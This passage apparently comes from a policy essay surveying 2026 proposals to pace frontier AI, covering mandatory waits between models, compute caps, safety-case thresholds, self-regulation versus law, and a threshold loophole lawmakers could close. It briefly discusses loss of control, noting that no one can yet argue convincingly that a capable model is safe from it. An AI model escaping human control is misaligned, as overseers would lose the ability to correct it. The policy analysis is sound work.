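| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to runaway acceleration |

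These are medians with wide uncertainty. They come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown, and its August model did not predict the autumn's acceleration. The ranking is more believable than the dates, because a wait that applies to every new model delays each round of improvement, while a company that postpones one training run can continue its other research.

Many critics want stronger measures. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found a 14-day wait almost too inadequate for words. Such waits would add up to only 12 weeks over six generations of models. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. Amodei would protect the lead through export controls and better security.

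Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to blocking models only once they look dangerous, because the block may work less well than expected. A margin like the one in the hospital trigger partly answers this objection, but only if officials can say roughly when a model becomes dangerous. They can make a defensible guess for hacking. Loss of control is harder because nobody knows how to argue convincingly that a capable model is safe in this respect, so Westover expects companies to continue much as before, with official approval. That is a good reason to prefer waits and caps for loss of control, and to keep danger thresholds for harms that evaluators can test.

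Others question who should be in charge. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that embedded evaluators, unlike bank supervisors, are not backed by government penalties, and that Amodei's worries had not led Anthropic to delay its share sale. Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, which is the argument for a law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but one academic interviewed for *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) said the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

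Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled how a slowdown would work, so policymakers in a hurry may adopt a flawed version. Amodei's waiting period, for example, has a deadline and an agency that can extend it, but no measurement or threshold that defines "significantly greater". Suppose the law required a wait whenever a model's time horizon was at least twice that of the company's previous model. A company could then release four models, each with a horizon 1.8 times as long as the last, and reach more than ten times the original horizon without waiting. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.
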